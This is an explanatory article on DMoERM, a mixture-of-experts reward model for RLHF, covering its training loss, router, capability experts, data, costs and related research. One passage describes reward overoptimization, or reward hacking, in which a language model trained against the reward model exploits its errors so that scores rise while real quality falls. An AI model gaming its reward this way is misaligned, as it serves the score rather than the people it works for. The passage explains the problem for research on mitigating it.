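# DMoERM: a double-layer mixture-of-experts reward model

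## Reward models, noisy preferences and what DMoERM set out to fix

DMoERM (double-layer mixture-of-experts reward model) is a reward model design for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training in which a language model learns to give the kind of answers people prefer. Shanghaoran Quan of Beihang University, the sole author, presented it in *DMoERM* (2024), a preprint posted on 2 March and revised on 28 April. The Association for Computational Linguistics published the paper that August in the *Findings* volume of its annual conference.

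Quan argued that training an ordinary reward model on many kinds of task makes it worse at each of them, and that the human judgements it learns from are unreliable. DMoERM tries to fix these problems with two layers. In the outer layer, a router classifies the prompt as one of five types of task and passes it to a reward model for that type. In the inner layer, five or six small experts within that reward model each judge one quality of the answer, such as logic or empathy, and a small network turns their outputs into a single score.

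### How a reward model learns and what it is for

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Its training data consist of preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a label marking the one a person judged better.

Call the prompt x, the preferred answer y₁, the rejected answer y₂ and the model's score r. Training adjusts the model so as to lower this quantity, averaged over all the pairs:

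loss = −log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so σ of the gap between the two scores can represent the probability that a person prefers y₁. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. The loss depends only on the gap, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. Where annotators have ranked more than two answers, Quan averages the loss over every pair in the ranking.

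In theory, the loss also handles split opinion sensibly. If three people in four prefer y₁, the average loss is lowest when the gap is about 1.1, because σ(1.1) is about 0.75. A larger gap would increase the loss on the dissenting quarter of the labels by more than it would reduce the loss on the rest.

The usual test of a reward model is preference accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs it orders the same way as the human label. Quan calls this "consistency", but also uses that word for agreement between annotators.

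Developers use the finished model in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the user receives the one with the highest reward score. The language model itself does not change. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), by contrast, is a reinforcement learning algorithm that does change it, in many small steps, towards answers that earn more reward. PPO for language models normally subtracts a penalty from the reward:

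adjusted reward = reward − β × KL

KL is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's answers have moved from the original model's, and β sets how heavily that movement counts.

Both methods have the same problem. The reward model only approximates what people want, and optimizing hard against it exploits its errors. Quan describes this overoptimization as a pattern in which the reward score keeps rising, while quality by the true standard rises for a while and then often falls. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) treats overoptimization as another name for reward hacking and counts it among the critical challenges in training reward models. A common remedy is to combine the scores of several reward models, and Quan tests DMoERM against three versions of this.

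A mixture of experts is a model made of several specialised parts, with a rule for choosing or combining them. The idea goes back to the early 1990s. The mixture is sparse if the rule picks only one or a few parts for each input, and dense if every part contributes. DMoERM's outer layer is sparse and its inner layer is dense. Quan presents the work as the first to bring the idea into reward modelling. By 2026, mixture-of-experts reward models had become an established family. *Beyond Routing Weights* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard form in which a router gives each expert a weight based on the prompt, and the reward is the weighted average of the experts' scores. DMoERM differs from this form in both layers, since its router picks a single task model and a trained network combines the experts inside that model.

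A mixture of experts is an architecture and Bradley–Terry is a training method, so a reward model can use both. Zhong and colleagues list as an open question whether mixtures of experts, including DMoERM, are better than "the BT model", which, taken literally, treats the two as alternatives. DMoERM trains with the Bradley–Terry loss given above, and Wang and colleagues call that objective conventional for the whole family.

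LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is an efficient way to fine-tune a large model. It keeps the model's own weights fixed and trains only small matrices added beside them. For a 2,048 by 2,048 weight matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 4.2 million numbers. LoRA at rank 32, the setting Quan uses, adjusts about 131,000, split between two thin matrices. One base model can therefore carry several specialised versions with little extra memory, which makes a set of five or six experts per task practical.

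### Mixed tasks and disagreeing annotators

The first problem Quan raises is multi-task disturbance. A good roleplay reply and a good factual answer have different qualities, and a model that learns to score both may score each less well. Quan supports this with a small experiment on three tasks. The outer layer is meant to address this problem.

Quan's second complaint is about the labels. He cites three earlier studies to put agreement between human annotators at 60% to 75%, and concludes that the labelled data contain "a minimum of 25%" noise, which the inner layer is meant to address. But if noise means wrong labels, the 25% minimum does not follow from those agreement rates.

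Suppose each pair has a correct label, and two annotators each get it wrong at a rate e, independently of one another. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate a is

a = (1 − e)² + e²

and solving for the error rate, on the assumption that annotators do better than chance, gives

e = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2

At 75% agreement the error rate is about 15%, and at 60% agreement it is about 28%. An error rate of 25% corresponds to 62.5% agreement, near the bottom of the range Quan quotes. The error rate is lower than the disagreement rate because when two annotators disagree about which answer is better, only one of them is wrong.

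Independence is a strong assumption, though, and dropping it usually raises the estimated error rate. Annotators may share a bias, such as a liking for long answers, which makes them agree on the wrong label more often than the formula predicts. Some pairs are also much harder than others. If half the pairs are obvious and the other half are so close that annotators choose at random, overall agreement is 75% and the average error rate is 25%, which matches Quan's figure. Without any assumption about how errors coincide, 75% agreement implies only that the average error rate is at least 12.5%, so Quan's figure is possible but is not the minimum.

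The calculation is less convincing in the coin-toss case, because when two answers are that close, it is doubtful that one of them is "correct". Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied such disagreement in *Diverging Preferences*, using two datasets in which several people had judged each pair. Setting aside cases where the annotators had only ties or slight preferences, they found opposed preferences in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted the causes. Verbosity played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disputes and 44% of the HelpSteer2 disputes. Underspecified prompts, which led to answers based on different but valid interpretations, played a part in about a fifth. Outright errors in the answers played a part in only 14% and 24%, respectively.

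The researchers estimated these shares by reading a few hundred examples themselves, and they agreed moderately on the causes (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was just under 0.6). Some disagreement is surely error, and Zhong and colleagues identify annotators' unequal expertise as one source of it, especially in knowledge-heavy tasks. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that dissenting labels are mostly mistakes.

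Disagreement between annotators matters for reward models because, in practice, split opinions did not produce the small score gaps described earlier. Zhang and colleagues trained standard reward models and found that the gaps on disputed pairs were similar to those on pairs where people agreed, even when they trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority's. Training a language model on such scores pushes it firmly towards one group's taste.

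Quan's explanation for the disagreement falls somewhere between error and taste. Quan says people find it hard to choose because one answer is often better in one respect and worse in another, for example more helpful but less harmless. Two careful annotators could agree on both facts and still rank the answers differently, because they weigh the two qualities differently. Judging the qualities separately might well reduce disagreement caused by carelessness, but it cannot settle whose weights are right, and DMoERM still produces one score for everybody. *PrefMoE* (2026), a later paper on reward models that score sequences of states and actions, assumes that annotators may apply different criteria and uses experts to avoid averaging their conflicting signals.

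### The annotation study

Before building the model, Quan tried the idea on people, inspired by chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model reasons more accurately by writing out intermediate steps. Quan randomly split 200 pairs of answers to text-creation prompts into two groups. For the first group, three annotators said which answer they preferred. For the second, the annotators compared the answers on five capability points, Quan's term for qualities judged separately, before giving an overall preference. The five points were how well the answer fits the request, expressiveness, readability, richness of content, and logic.

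Agreement was clearly higher on the individual capability points than on a direct overall judgement. Agreement on the final overall preference also rose, by about 5 percentage points. The extra questions slowed the annotators by only about 10%, because they already spent most of their time reading the prompts and answers.

The low cost is a useful finding for anyone who runs an annotation team. The gain in overall agreement is less certain. If each group had 100 pairs and agreement was around 70%, the standard error of the difference would be close to 5 points, so a gap of this size could easily be due to chance. The two groups also contained different pairs, and the study covered only one type of task.

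Even a solid gain in agreement would have two possible explanations. Working through the five points may have made people more careful. By the formula above, a rise from 70% to 75% would then mean the error rate fell from about 18% to 15%. Or people may have taken the list as a guide to what to value, which would raise agreement by making their preferences more alike, without removing mistakes. The study is also somewhat removed from the model that followed, because a commercial language model, not people, supplies the capability labels used to train DMoERM's experts.

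### The data

Quan's dataset has 21,680 items. Each has a conversation that ends in a user's query, and several ranked answers to that query. Over 98% of the material is in Chinese. Conversations average 3.72 turns and range from 1 to 27, where a turn is one query and one reply. Roleplay conversations are the longest on average, at 5.32 turns, and text-creation conversations are the shortest, at 2.96.

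| Category | Items | Share of all items |
|---|---|---|
| Text creation | 6,498 | 30.0% |
| Roleplay | 4,150 | 19.1% |
| Objective knowledge questions | 3,595 | 16.6% |
| Subjective knowledge questions | 3,413 | 15.7% |
| Chitchat | 3,315 | 15.3% |
| Others | 709 | 3.3% |
| All | 21,680 | 100% |

The "others", which include logical reasoning, mathematics, code and translation, make up about 3% of the items. Text creation, roleplay and chitchat account for 64%, and much of the disagreement on these tasks is probably about taste.

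Two annotators judged each item. They agreed 74% of the time on average, at the upper end of the range Quan criticizes, and settled the remaining cases by discussion. The final labels are therefore better than the raw agreement rate suggests, but how much better depends on the discussions. Under the independent-error model, 74% agreement means that each annotator errs about 15% of the time and that both err on about 2% of pairs. The final error rate would then be about 2% if discussion always led to the right answer, and about 15% if it did no better than a coin toss.

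The data came from a commercial source, though later versions of the paper make this less clear. In the first version of the preprint, Quan calls the dataset Ernie-rlhf, after the language models of the Chinese technology company Baidu, and explains that most of the prompts were submitted to a commercial language model's API. He also thanks Baidu's annotation team, describes the study as part of an "Ernie Data Flywheel Construction initiative", and promises that no user's data appear in both the training set and the validation or test sets. In the April revision, he drops the name and promises only that the training and test sets do not overlap. This is a weaker guarantee, because similar requests from one person could appear in both sets.

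In the project's code repository, Quan calls the dataset mtmc-rlhf and announces its release on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Quan also offers both code and data in the preprint's abstract, but only the code in the abstract in the conference proceedings, so it is unclear whether the dataset is still available for download.

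## The outer layer: one reward model for each type of task

The five tasks with their own reward models are text creation, roleplay, objective knowledge questions, subjective knowledge questions and chitchat.

### How the router chooses

Quan trains the router, a small classifier, on category labels beforehand and then freezes it, so training the reward models does not change it. For an input x, the router computes a score E for each task, t₀ to t₄, and picks the task with the highest one:

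chosen = argmax E(tₑ | x), over e = 0, …, 4

reward = RM_chosen(x)

One of Quan's sample prompts is a request for a brief description of the smell of dim sum drifting out of a box. Suppose the router gives text creation 0.90 and the other four tasks 0.10 between them. The text-creation model takes the prompt and a candidate answer as input, evaluates qualities such as expressiveness and readability, and returns a reward of, say, 0.7. The same model might give a second answer 0.6. The other four models don't run. The router's confidence doesn't affect the reward, so both rewards would be the same if the router had given text creation 0.35 and the next most likely task 0.33.

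Sending each prompt to a single model takes little compute, but it works badly for some prompts. If a user asks a roleplay character a factual question, only one of the two relevant models scores the answer. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) describes a softer router that learns from preference pairs without task labels. It usually puts most of the weight on one expert, but gives some to a second when a prompt mixes subjects. It also separated science questions from humanities questions, although the evaluation labels put both under "academic". Quan set DMoERM's five categories by hand, so they cannot adjust to the data. In either design, the router explains only part of a score because, as Wang and colleagues point out, routing weights show which prompts an expert receives but not how it scores the answers.

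The same task model needs to score every answer to a prompt, because different models' scores have no common scale. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on score gaps, so each model can end up with its own baseline and spread. Best-of-n sampling compares answers to one prompt, so it is safe if the router reads only the prompt. (Quan writes x for the input to both the router and the reward model, so it is slightly unclear whether the router also reads the answer.) PPO on a mixture of tasks is harder, because a task whose model gives more widely spread scores could dominate the updates. Quan shifts each reward model's scores to a mean of zero, but this does not equalize the spread. The optimization experiments don't test this problem, because the main ones use only roleplay and those on an outside benchmark use DMoERM without the outer layer.

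Quan does not say in the paper or the code repository's documentation how often the router picks the right task. Quan also does not explain how the system handles the "others" category. The router has no class for these 709 items, yet Quan reports 63.0% accuracy on them for the smallest full model, so at least one of the task models must have scored them.

### The cost of storing five models

For each task, Quan fine-tunes all the weights of a separate copy of the base model. The base model in the main experiments is Qwen-1.8B-Chat, a 1.8-billion-parameter language model from Alibaba. Five copies have about 9 billion parameters in total, excluding the small LoRA additions. At 16 bits per parameter, they take up about 18 GB, compared with 3.6 GB for one copy. Quan also tests a 14-billion-parameter base model, which brings the total to 70 billion.

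Quan says that DMoERM improves accuracy "without increasing the amount of training data or model parameters". This is roughly true of the base parameters that score any one input, but not of the parameters a developer has to store. Quan implicitly acknowledges this by suggesting the version without the outer layer when memory is limited. The competing ensembles also need less storage than the full DMoERM, because Quan builds them with LoRA on one shared base.

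The task models could perhaps share a base as well. Namgoong, Jung and colleagues tested a similar outer layer, with a router that sends each prompt to one of five domain-specific reward models, in *Exploring Domain Robust Lightweight Reward Models based on Router Mechanism* (2024). They used DeBERTaV3, a much smaller language model. Five full copies and a router had 1,110 million parameters in total and reached 70.0% accuracy on average. When they replaced the copies with LoRA adapters on a single shared model, the system had 197 million parameters and reached 69.8%, but switching adapters made it slower to run. Quan did not try this for the outer layer, where it might save most of the extra storage.

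### The mixed-task experiment

Quan's direct evidence for multi-task disturbance comes from training an ordinary reward model on different combinations of three tasks and testing it on each task. The figures are preference accuracies, so guessing would give 50%.

| Training data | Roleplay | Chitchat | Text creation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roleplay | 56.7% | 51.1% | 49.8% |
| Chitchat | 52.4% | 54.3% | 50.3% |
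| Text creation | 50.8% | 51.0% | 58.1% |
| Roleplay and chitchat | 54.2% | 52.6% | 50.2% |
| Roleplay and text creation | 53.3% | 50.9% | 55.6% |
| Chitchat and text creation | 51.7% | 52.5% | 56.4% |
| All three | 52.0% | 51.5% | 54.8% |

For each task, the model trained on that task alone does best. Training on all three tasks instead lowers accuracy from 56.7% to 52.0% on roleplay, from 54.3% to 51.5% on chitchat and from 58.1% to 54.8% on text creation. These losses are large relative to the models' margin over guessing, which for roleplay falls from 6.7 points to 2.0. Models trained on one task are also close to guessing on the other two, so what they learned barely transferred.

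Quan gives no margins of error. With 1,000 test pairs per task, each figure would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, which would make the chitchat drop hard to distinguish from chance. But the pattern is consistent, since accuracy on a task falls each time another task's data is added to its own.

Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, set out how such interference can arise. Let gₑ be the gradient for task e, the direction in which a change to the shared parameters raises that task's loss fastest. A training step of size η moves the parameters against the weighted sum of all the tasks' gradients, with weights λ. To a first approximation, the loss on task e then changes by

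−η [ λₑ ‖gₑ‖² + Σ λ_d (gₑ · g_d) ], summing over every other task d

The first term in the brackets always reduces the loss on task e. Another task d helps if the product gₑ · g_d is positive, meaning the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, and hurts if it is negative. Mixing tasks can therefore make a model better or worse, depending on the tasks.

### How much the outer layer adds

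Quan measures the outer layer's contribution by comparing the full DMoERM with the version without that layer. Adding the layer raises overall accuracy from 67.0% to 70.7% with the 1.8-billion-parameter base, from 68.4% to 72.1% at 7 billion, and from 69.6% to 73.2% at 14 billion. The gain is nearly the same at each size, so it is probably not due to chance in one training run.

The version without the outer layer pools the tasks, but it also replaces the task-specific capability points with five general ones: fit to the request, logic, conversational sense, richness of content and readability. The gain could therefore come from separating the tasks, from better-chosen capability points, or from both.

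According to a note to Quan's main results, the trained models' overall scores come from training on all the data and are not averages of the category scores. This implies that the category scores come from training on one category at a time. Consistent with this, the single model's scores for text creation and chitchat exactly match those in the mixed-task experiment for training and testing on the same task. Its roleplay score is 57.6% in the main results but 56.7% in the mixed-task experiment, possibly because two digits were swapped.

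If so, the average of the category scores, weighted by category size, estimates the score from separate training. The difference between that average and the overall score is then the loss from pooling. The averages below are calculated from Quan's figures.

| Base model | Single model: separate / pooled | Without outer layer: separate / pooled | Full DMoERM, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion | 58.3% / 58.2% | 67.7% / 67.0% | 70.7% |
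| 7 billion | 59.4% / 59.2% | 69.2% / 68.4% | 72.1% |
| 14 billion | 60.5% / 60.5% | 70.4% / 69.6% | 73.2% |

Pooling lowers the single model's score by at most 0.2 points. This calculation assumes that the test set has the same mix of categories as the whole dataset, and GPT-4's scores support that assumption. Quan did not train GPT-4, so its overall score should be the weighted average of its category scores. Weighting those scores by the dataset's mix gives both of GPT-4's reported totals, 59.5% and 62.3%.

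This is hard to reconcile with the mixed-task experiment, where pooling three tasks lowered their scores by about 3.6 points on average. Those tasks make up 64% of the data. If their scores fell as much when Quan pooled all the categories, the remaining categories must have gained about 6 points to keep the total steady. Knowledge questions may have benefited that much from the extra data, but Quan reports no category scores for a pooled model.

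The same check suggests that pooling explains only 0.7 to 0.8 points of the outer layer's gain of roughly 3.7. The rest appears even when both versions train on one category at a time, where the only difference Quan describes is the choice of capability points. Yet for text creation, the general and task-specific lists share four of their five capability points, and the full model still leads by 3.6 points at the smallest size. It seems unlikely that replacing "conversational sense" with "expressiveness" explains that lead, so most of the outer layer's gain remains unexplained, though it may well be real.

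### Later work on interference

Su and colleagues found clearer signs of interference in generative reward models, which write a critique before giving a verdict. A 7-billion-parameter model trained only on mathematics correctly judged 96.4% of the mathematics pairs in RewardBench, a standard test set. This fell to 94.0% when they added code to the training data, and to 92.6% when they added safety as well. But training on mathematics alone raised accuracy on code from 86.8% to 91.6%, and adding the other domains raised it further.

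Their remedy also starts with a specialist for each domain, but uses the specialists only to teach a single student model. The student writes critiques, and the specialist for the relevant domain guides it word by word. On 12 test sets, the student averaged 79.5%, against 79.1% for the specialists in their own domains. A developer can therefore get the benefit of separate training without storing several models or running a router.

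Other results suggest that a single model or set of instructions is sometimes enough. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports that one written evaluation guide covering several domains helped stronger language models act as judges, but either did not help models with 4 and 8 billion parameters or made them slightly worse. The paper attributes the smaller models' results to difficulty following complicated instructions, which is a different problem from conflicting gradients. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), a language model trained on mathematics and chat together, with one reward model scoring both, kept its gains in mathematics. That experiment mixed tasks when training the language model and did not examine how to train the reward model.

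The case for a specialist looks strongest in roleplay. In *RoleRMBench & RoleRM*, Ding, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested 17 existing open reward models on pairs of roleplay answers. The models' average accuracies ranged from 47.2% to 70.6%, and two were below 50%. RoleRM, an 8-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained on rankings of roleplay answers, reached 88.3%. Part of that lead may come from learning the benchmark's standards in training, because the annotators who ranked the training answers used the same list of qualities. The comparison also doesn't separate the benefit of adding roleplay data from the benefit of leaving other data out.

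### Later work on routing

The closest comparison with Quan's outer layer is by Namgoong and colleagues, who found little benefit from separate models. One pooled model with the same base scored 69.5%, half a point below a router with five full models. They treat differences of less than 2 points as statistically similar. Two of their five datasets could hardly show a difference, since every method scored about 50% on one and over 99% on the other. On the remaining three, the routed models scored 1.3 and 2.0 points higher than the pooled model on two and 0.1 points lower on the third.

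Quan claims to have been the first to use a mixture of experts in reward modelling. Namgoong and colleagues published in the same *Findings* volume, but Quan's preprint came out in March 2024 and theirs in July, so the claim holds against their work. In *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, Wu and Lu (2025) make a narrower claim for LASER, another method from 2024, calling it the first to route individual inputs among reward models during RLHF. LASER learns which of several existing reward models to use as training proceeds, whereas Quan's router follows fixed task labels.

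Wu and Lu also measured a router's accuracy on unfamiliar data. Their router reads the prompt and both answers, then predicts which of four reward models will judge the pair correctly. They tested it only on pairs that at least one of the four models got right, so a perfect router would have scored 100%. On data similar to the router's training set, the model it chose was right 90.3% of the time, against 81.4% for the best single model. On a different benchmark, the lead shrank to 0.3 percentage points. Recognizing a task is probably easier than predicting which model will be right, but the result is still a reason to test DMoERM's frozen router on prompts from other sources.

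A more capable router can do better. In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model choose among 50 existing reward models for each of 400 test items, based on the query, the answers and descriptions of the reward models. Accuracy was 90.4% when GPT-5.1 chose, 88.2% when the older GPT-4o chose, and 78.4% when the choice was random. Using the best single reward model for every item gave 87.2%, and a perfect choice every time would have given 93.5%.

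## The inner layer: experts that each judge one quality of an answer

Once the router picks a task, that task's model scores the answer using one expert per capability point. Quan chose the points by hand.

| Task | Capability points |
|---|---|
| Roleplay | personality and emotional investment; conversational sense; empathy; relationship traits; personalized expression; richness of content |
| Chitchat | conversational sense; proactivity; expression of emotion; empathy; richness of content |
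| Subjective knowledge questions | persuasiveness; logic; richness of viewpoints; breadth of knowledge; focus on the question |
| Objective knowledge questions | correctness; objectivity; reasoning; logic; depth of knowledge; focus on the question |
| Text creation | fit to the request; expressiveness; readability; richness of content; logic |

Roleplay, the task whose training Quan reports in most detail, shows how the parts work together.

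### Capability labels from a language model

An empathy expert needs pairs of answers labeled by which one is more empathetic. Quan got these labels from ERNIE Bot, Baidu's commercial language model. Quan gave the model the user's query, two answers and the name of one capability point, such as empathy, and asked which answer was better on that point. The first numeral in the reply, 1 or 2, became the label.

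In Quan's sample case, a user asks whether to quit a job without another one lined up. The first answer lists factors to consider, while the second asks about the user's savings and prospects before giving advice. The second rates higher on conversational sense because the first reads more like an article.

Language models that compare two answers tend to favour one position. Quan therefore submits each pair to ERNIE Bot twice, with the order swapped, and keeps it only if the same answer wins both times. This check would remove every pair if ERNIE Bot always chose the first answer, but only half of them if it guessed at random. The check can also miss a misread reply. A reply that opens with "Compared with Response 1, Response 2 is better" counts as a vote for Response 1, so if both replies name the losing answer first, the pair is kept with the wrong label.

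To save money, Quan left out the conversation history. Roleplay conversations average 5.32 turns, so ERNIE Bot typically judged the last exchange without the four or so before it. Those earlier turns often establish who the character is and how the character knows the user. Any judge would probably struggle to assess relationship traits reliably without them, though judgements of content richness probably suffer less. Quan calls the results satisfactory, but does not compare labels made with and without the history or check the labels against human judgements of the same points.

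Asking about one point at a time is good practice. The main experiments in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) do the same to limit the halo effect, in which a general impression of an answer affects the ratings of its separate qualities. But a model may still not judge each quality separately. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) cites evidence that language models often confuse criteria such as fluency and relevance, and that they follow their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt.

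The halo effect varies a lot between models. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured it in 12 language models that scored essays on several traits. After adjusting for real differences between essays, the correlation between a model's trait scores averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. One group of trained human raters showed almost no halo effect, and another showed about as much as the average model. Quan doesn't report how often ERNIE Bot's six labels for a roleplay pair favoured the same answer. If they nearly always did, the six experts may have learned to judge much the same thing.

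### The three training phases

| Phase | What Quan trains | Data and labels | Roleplay test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The whole base model | 60% of the task's preference data, with human labels | 56% |
| 2 | One LoRA expert per capability point | All the task's answer pairs, with ERNIE Bot's labels where its verdicts were consistent | 80% to 86%, depending on the point |
| 3 | The aggregation network only | The other 40% of the preference data, with human labels | 68% |

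Phase 1 produces an ordinary reward model for roleplay. Its accuracy rises quickly on the training pairs but slowly on the test pairs, where it levels off at 56%. That pattern suggests the model is mostly memorizing.

In phase 2, Quan starts each expert from the phase 1 model and trains its rank-32 LoRA matrices and a new scoring head, the small final layer that turns the model's internal representation into a score. In phase 3, Quan removes the six heads, freezes everything else and trains the aggregation network to predict people's overall preferences. In every phase, Quan checks accuracy on a validation set every 100 steps, stops after 20 checks without improvement and keeps the best version.

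Quan does not explain the 60/40 split, but splitting the data makes sense because the base model has partly memorized the human labels from phase 1. A network trained on the same pairs could learn to rely on that memory, which would be useless for new answers. The separation is incomplete, though, because phase 2 trains the experts on all the pairs with machine labels, including those used in phase 3. Their representations may be more reliable on the phase 3 answers than on new ones.

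The phase 2 accuracies measure agreement with ERNIE Bot's filtered labels rather than with people, which may partly explain why they are high compared with the 74% agreement between Quan's annotators. The filter removes many close comparisons, and one language model's labels are probably easier to predict than the judgements of a team of annotators. An expert could also score well by learning a superficial cue, such as length, that influenced ERNIE Bot's labels.

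The final 68% measures agreement with people. Quan takes the rise from 56% as proof that training and combining the experts works. Phase 3 also adds human labels that phase 1 did not use. These can explain only a small part of the rise, because a single reward model trained on the roleplay data reaches just 57.6%. The rest must come from the structure, the extra machine labels, or both.

### From six representations to one reward

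Let x be the prompt and answer together. The expert for capability point i computes

zᵢ = (W_base + ΔWᵢ) x

rᵢ = σ(wᵢ · zᵢ + bᵢ)

W_base is the phase 1 model's weights, and ΔWᵢ is the expert's LoRA addition. The representation zᵢ is a list of numbers that encodes the text, and the head, with weights wᵢ and offset bᵢ, turns it into a score between 0 and 1. The first formula is simplified, because the actual model has many layers and Quan adds LoRA matrices to each.

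The final reward does not use the six scores. The aggregation network joins the six representations end to end and passes the result through two layers:

z = z₀ ⊕ z₁ ⊕ … ⊕ z₅

r = σ( W₁ PReLU(W₀ z + B₀) + B₁ )

Phase 3 sets the weights W₀ and W₁ and the offsets B₀ and B₁. PReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a learned factor, which lets the network represent combinations that a weighted sum cannot.

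Quan feeds the network representations because the capability points may be related in ways that single scores don't capture. Warmth, for example, suits a character who is the user's old friend but may spoil the portrayal of a villain. A network given only the six scores could learn that empathy matters less when another score is low, but it would lack information about which character was speaking, which the representations may contain. The argument is reasonable, but Quan reports no comparison with a network that uses only the scores.

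The final σ limits the probability the model can give to any preference, a side effect that Quan does not discuss. Every reward lies between 0 and 1, so the gap between two answers' rewards is always less than 1. The Bradley–Terry loss applies σ again to this gap, so the probability stays below σ(1), or about 73%, and the loss on a pair stays above −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If rewards were unbounded, a gap of 3 would reduce the loss to about 0.05.

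The scores can't represent even the three-to-one split of opinion discussed earlier, which requires a gap of about 1.1. Training on such pairs keeps pushing the preferred answer towards 1 and the other towards 0, where σ is nearly flat and learning slows down. Preference accuracy can still exceed 73%, because it depends only on which score is higher. In PPO, the bound could make answers with scores close to 1 hard to tell apart, but it also limits how much reward a language model can gain by exploiting an error.

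All of this assumes the code follows the printed formulas. The documentation in Quan's repository does not specify whether the loss uses the reward before or after the final σ. If it uses the reward before σ, training has no such limit.

### What the inner layer costs

The ERNIE Bot labels cost about $3,000, and Quan estimates that ChatGPT's API would have cost about ten times as much. Labelling one pair of answers per item on every capability point, in both orders, would take about 225,000 calls across the five tasks. That works out to a little over a cent per call, or less if Quan labelled several pairs per item.

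Training one task's model took about 80 hours of computing time on Nvidia A100 processors, roughly eight times as long as training a single reward model of the same size. Five tasks would take about 400 hours. Companies and even many university groups could manage that, but it is a lot for reward models with 1.8 billion parameters.

Running the model also takes a lot of computation. The LoRA additions change the internal calculations from the first layer onwards, so each expert has to process the prompt and answer separately. Scoring one roleplay answer takes six passes through the base model, compared with one for a single reward model and five for each of the competing ensembles. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes another mixture-of-experts reward model that avoids this extra computation by merging its experts into a single ordinary model after training. In its tests, preference accuracy was higher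 and there was less reward hacking than with standard reward models. Merging might suit DMoERM less well, because its aggregation network needs the experts' separate representations.

### Do the capability scores explain the reward?

An ordinary reward model gives a score without a reason. Quan argues that DMoERM is easier to interpret, because a developer can reattach the phase 2 heads and read a score for each capability point. These scores would show where an answer is strong or weak, and could help the developer find the expert responsible if the whole model performed badly.

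The experts' scores are still available after phase 3, which leaves the experts unchanged, so their old heads still work. But the aggregation network computes the final reward from the experts' representations and bypasses those heads, so the scores may not explain the reward. Each score depends on only one direction in its expert's representation. A change at a right angle to that direction leaves the score the same but can still change the reward. Two roleplay answers could therefore have identical scores on all six points and different rewards.

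Phase 3 does not prevent this, because the network learns from overall preferences and can use anything in the representations that helps predict them, including length or other features unrelated to the named points. Quan offers the interpretability claim as a discussion point and does not test it.

Wang, Mu and colleagues tested a related claim on other mixture-of-experts reward models in *Beyond Routing Weights*. Since a router weights the scores in those models, an expert's influence on a choice between two answers is

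contribution = routing weight × (score for the first answer − score for the second)

Suppose one expert scores the first answer 4 points higher and has a weight of 0.05, while another scores the second answer 1 point higher and has a weight of 0.95. Multiplying each difference by its weight gives 0.20 for the first answer and 0.95 for the second, so the second answer wins. Someone who looked only at the scores would give the 4-point difference too much importance and misread the decision.

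Wang and colleagues call their method CoCo, short for contribution contrast. For each expert in a model trained on preferences from Reddit, they selected the most characteristic examples by routing weight, by score gap and by contribution. The expert and the full model preferred the same answer on 78% of the examples selected by routing weight, 86% of those selected by score gap and 93% of those selected by contribution. When they trained a separate model to suit each method, agreement for score gap was only 62%. Even on examples selected by contribution, removing the expert reversed the model's choice only about 8% of the time.

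These results don't transfer directly, because DMoERM's inner layer has no routing weights and its network does not average scores. That makes an expert's influence harder to calculate, so there is even less reason to infer it from the scores. A developer could still run a removal test by replacing the empathy expert's representation with its average over many answers and counting how many preferences change.

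ArmoRM has a more direct link between scores and reward. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, trained it to predict ratings on 19 objectives, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small network reads the prompt and gives each objective a weight gᵢ, with all the weights adding up to 1. The reward is then

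reward = Σ gᵢ(prompt) × (ratingᵢ − λᵢ × verbosity rating)

Each λᵢ removes the correlation between an objective and verbosity. Each term in the sum is one objective's exact contribution, so a developer can see whether an answer won because of its correctness or its safety. ArmoRM needs only one pass through its 8-billion-parameter base model. It scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model it was built on, though it had additional training data.

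ArmoRM gives up some flexibility in return. It can change an objective's weight from prompt to prompt, but it cannot make the value of one quality depend on another quality of the same answer, as DMoERM's network can. The explanation is also only as good as the ratings. Most of the objectives correlated strongly with verbosity before the correction, which suggests they partly measured length. ERNIE Bot's capability labels could have a similar flaw, and Quan does not correct for it.

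### Experts without capability labels

DMoERM and ArmoRM both need labels for qualities chosen in advance. In *MiCRo*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) object that such labels are expensive and that a fixed list of qualities cannot cover everything people value. They name DMoERM as a method that relies on hand-picked qualities. MiCRo instead learns several scoring heads from preference pairs that aren't labeled with the quality that decided the preference. A router weights the heads according to the prompt, and a second stage adjusts the router using about 50 examples for each quality of interest.

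MiCRo averaged 78.3% on HelpSteer2, against 71.1% for ArmoRM. On RPR, a dataset in which the preferred answer depends on a stated criterion, it scored 82.2% against ArmoRM's 84.0%. This is a strong result, because ArmoRM had more than 500,000 detailed labels and a larger base model. However, Shen and colleagues made the training pairs for this comparison from ratings of individual qualities and removed the names of the qualities, so the pairs still contained much of the information that detailed labels provide. When they trained MiCRo on a large collection of ordinary preference pairs, it scored 81.1% on RPR, only one point above a single scoring head.

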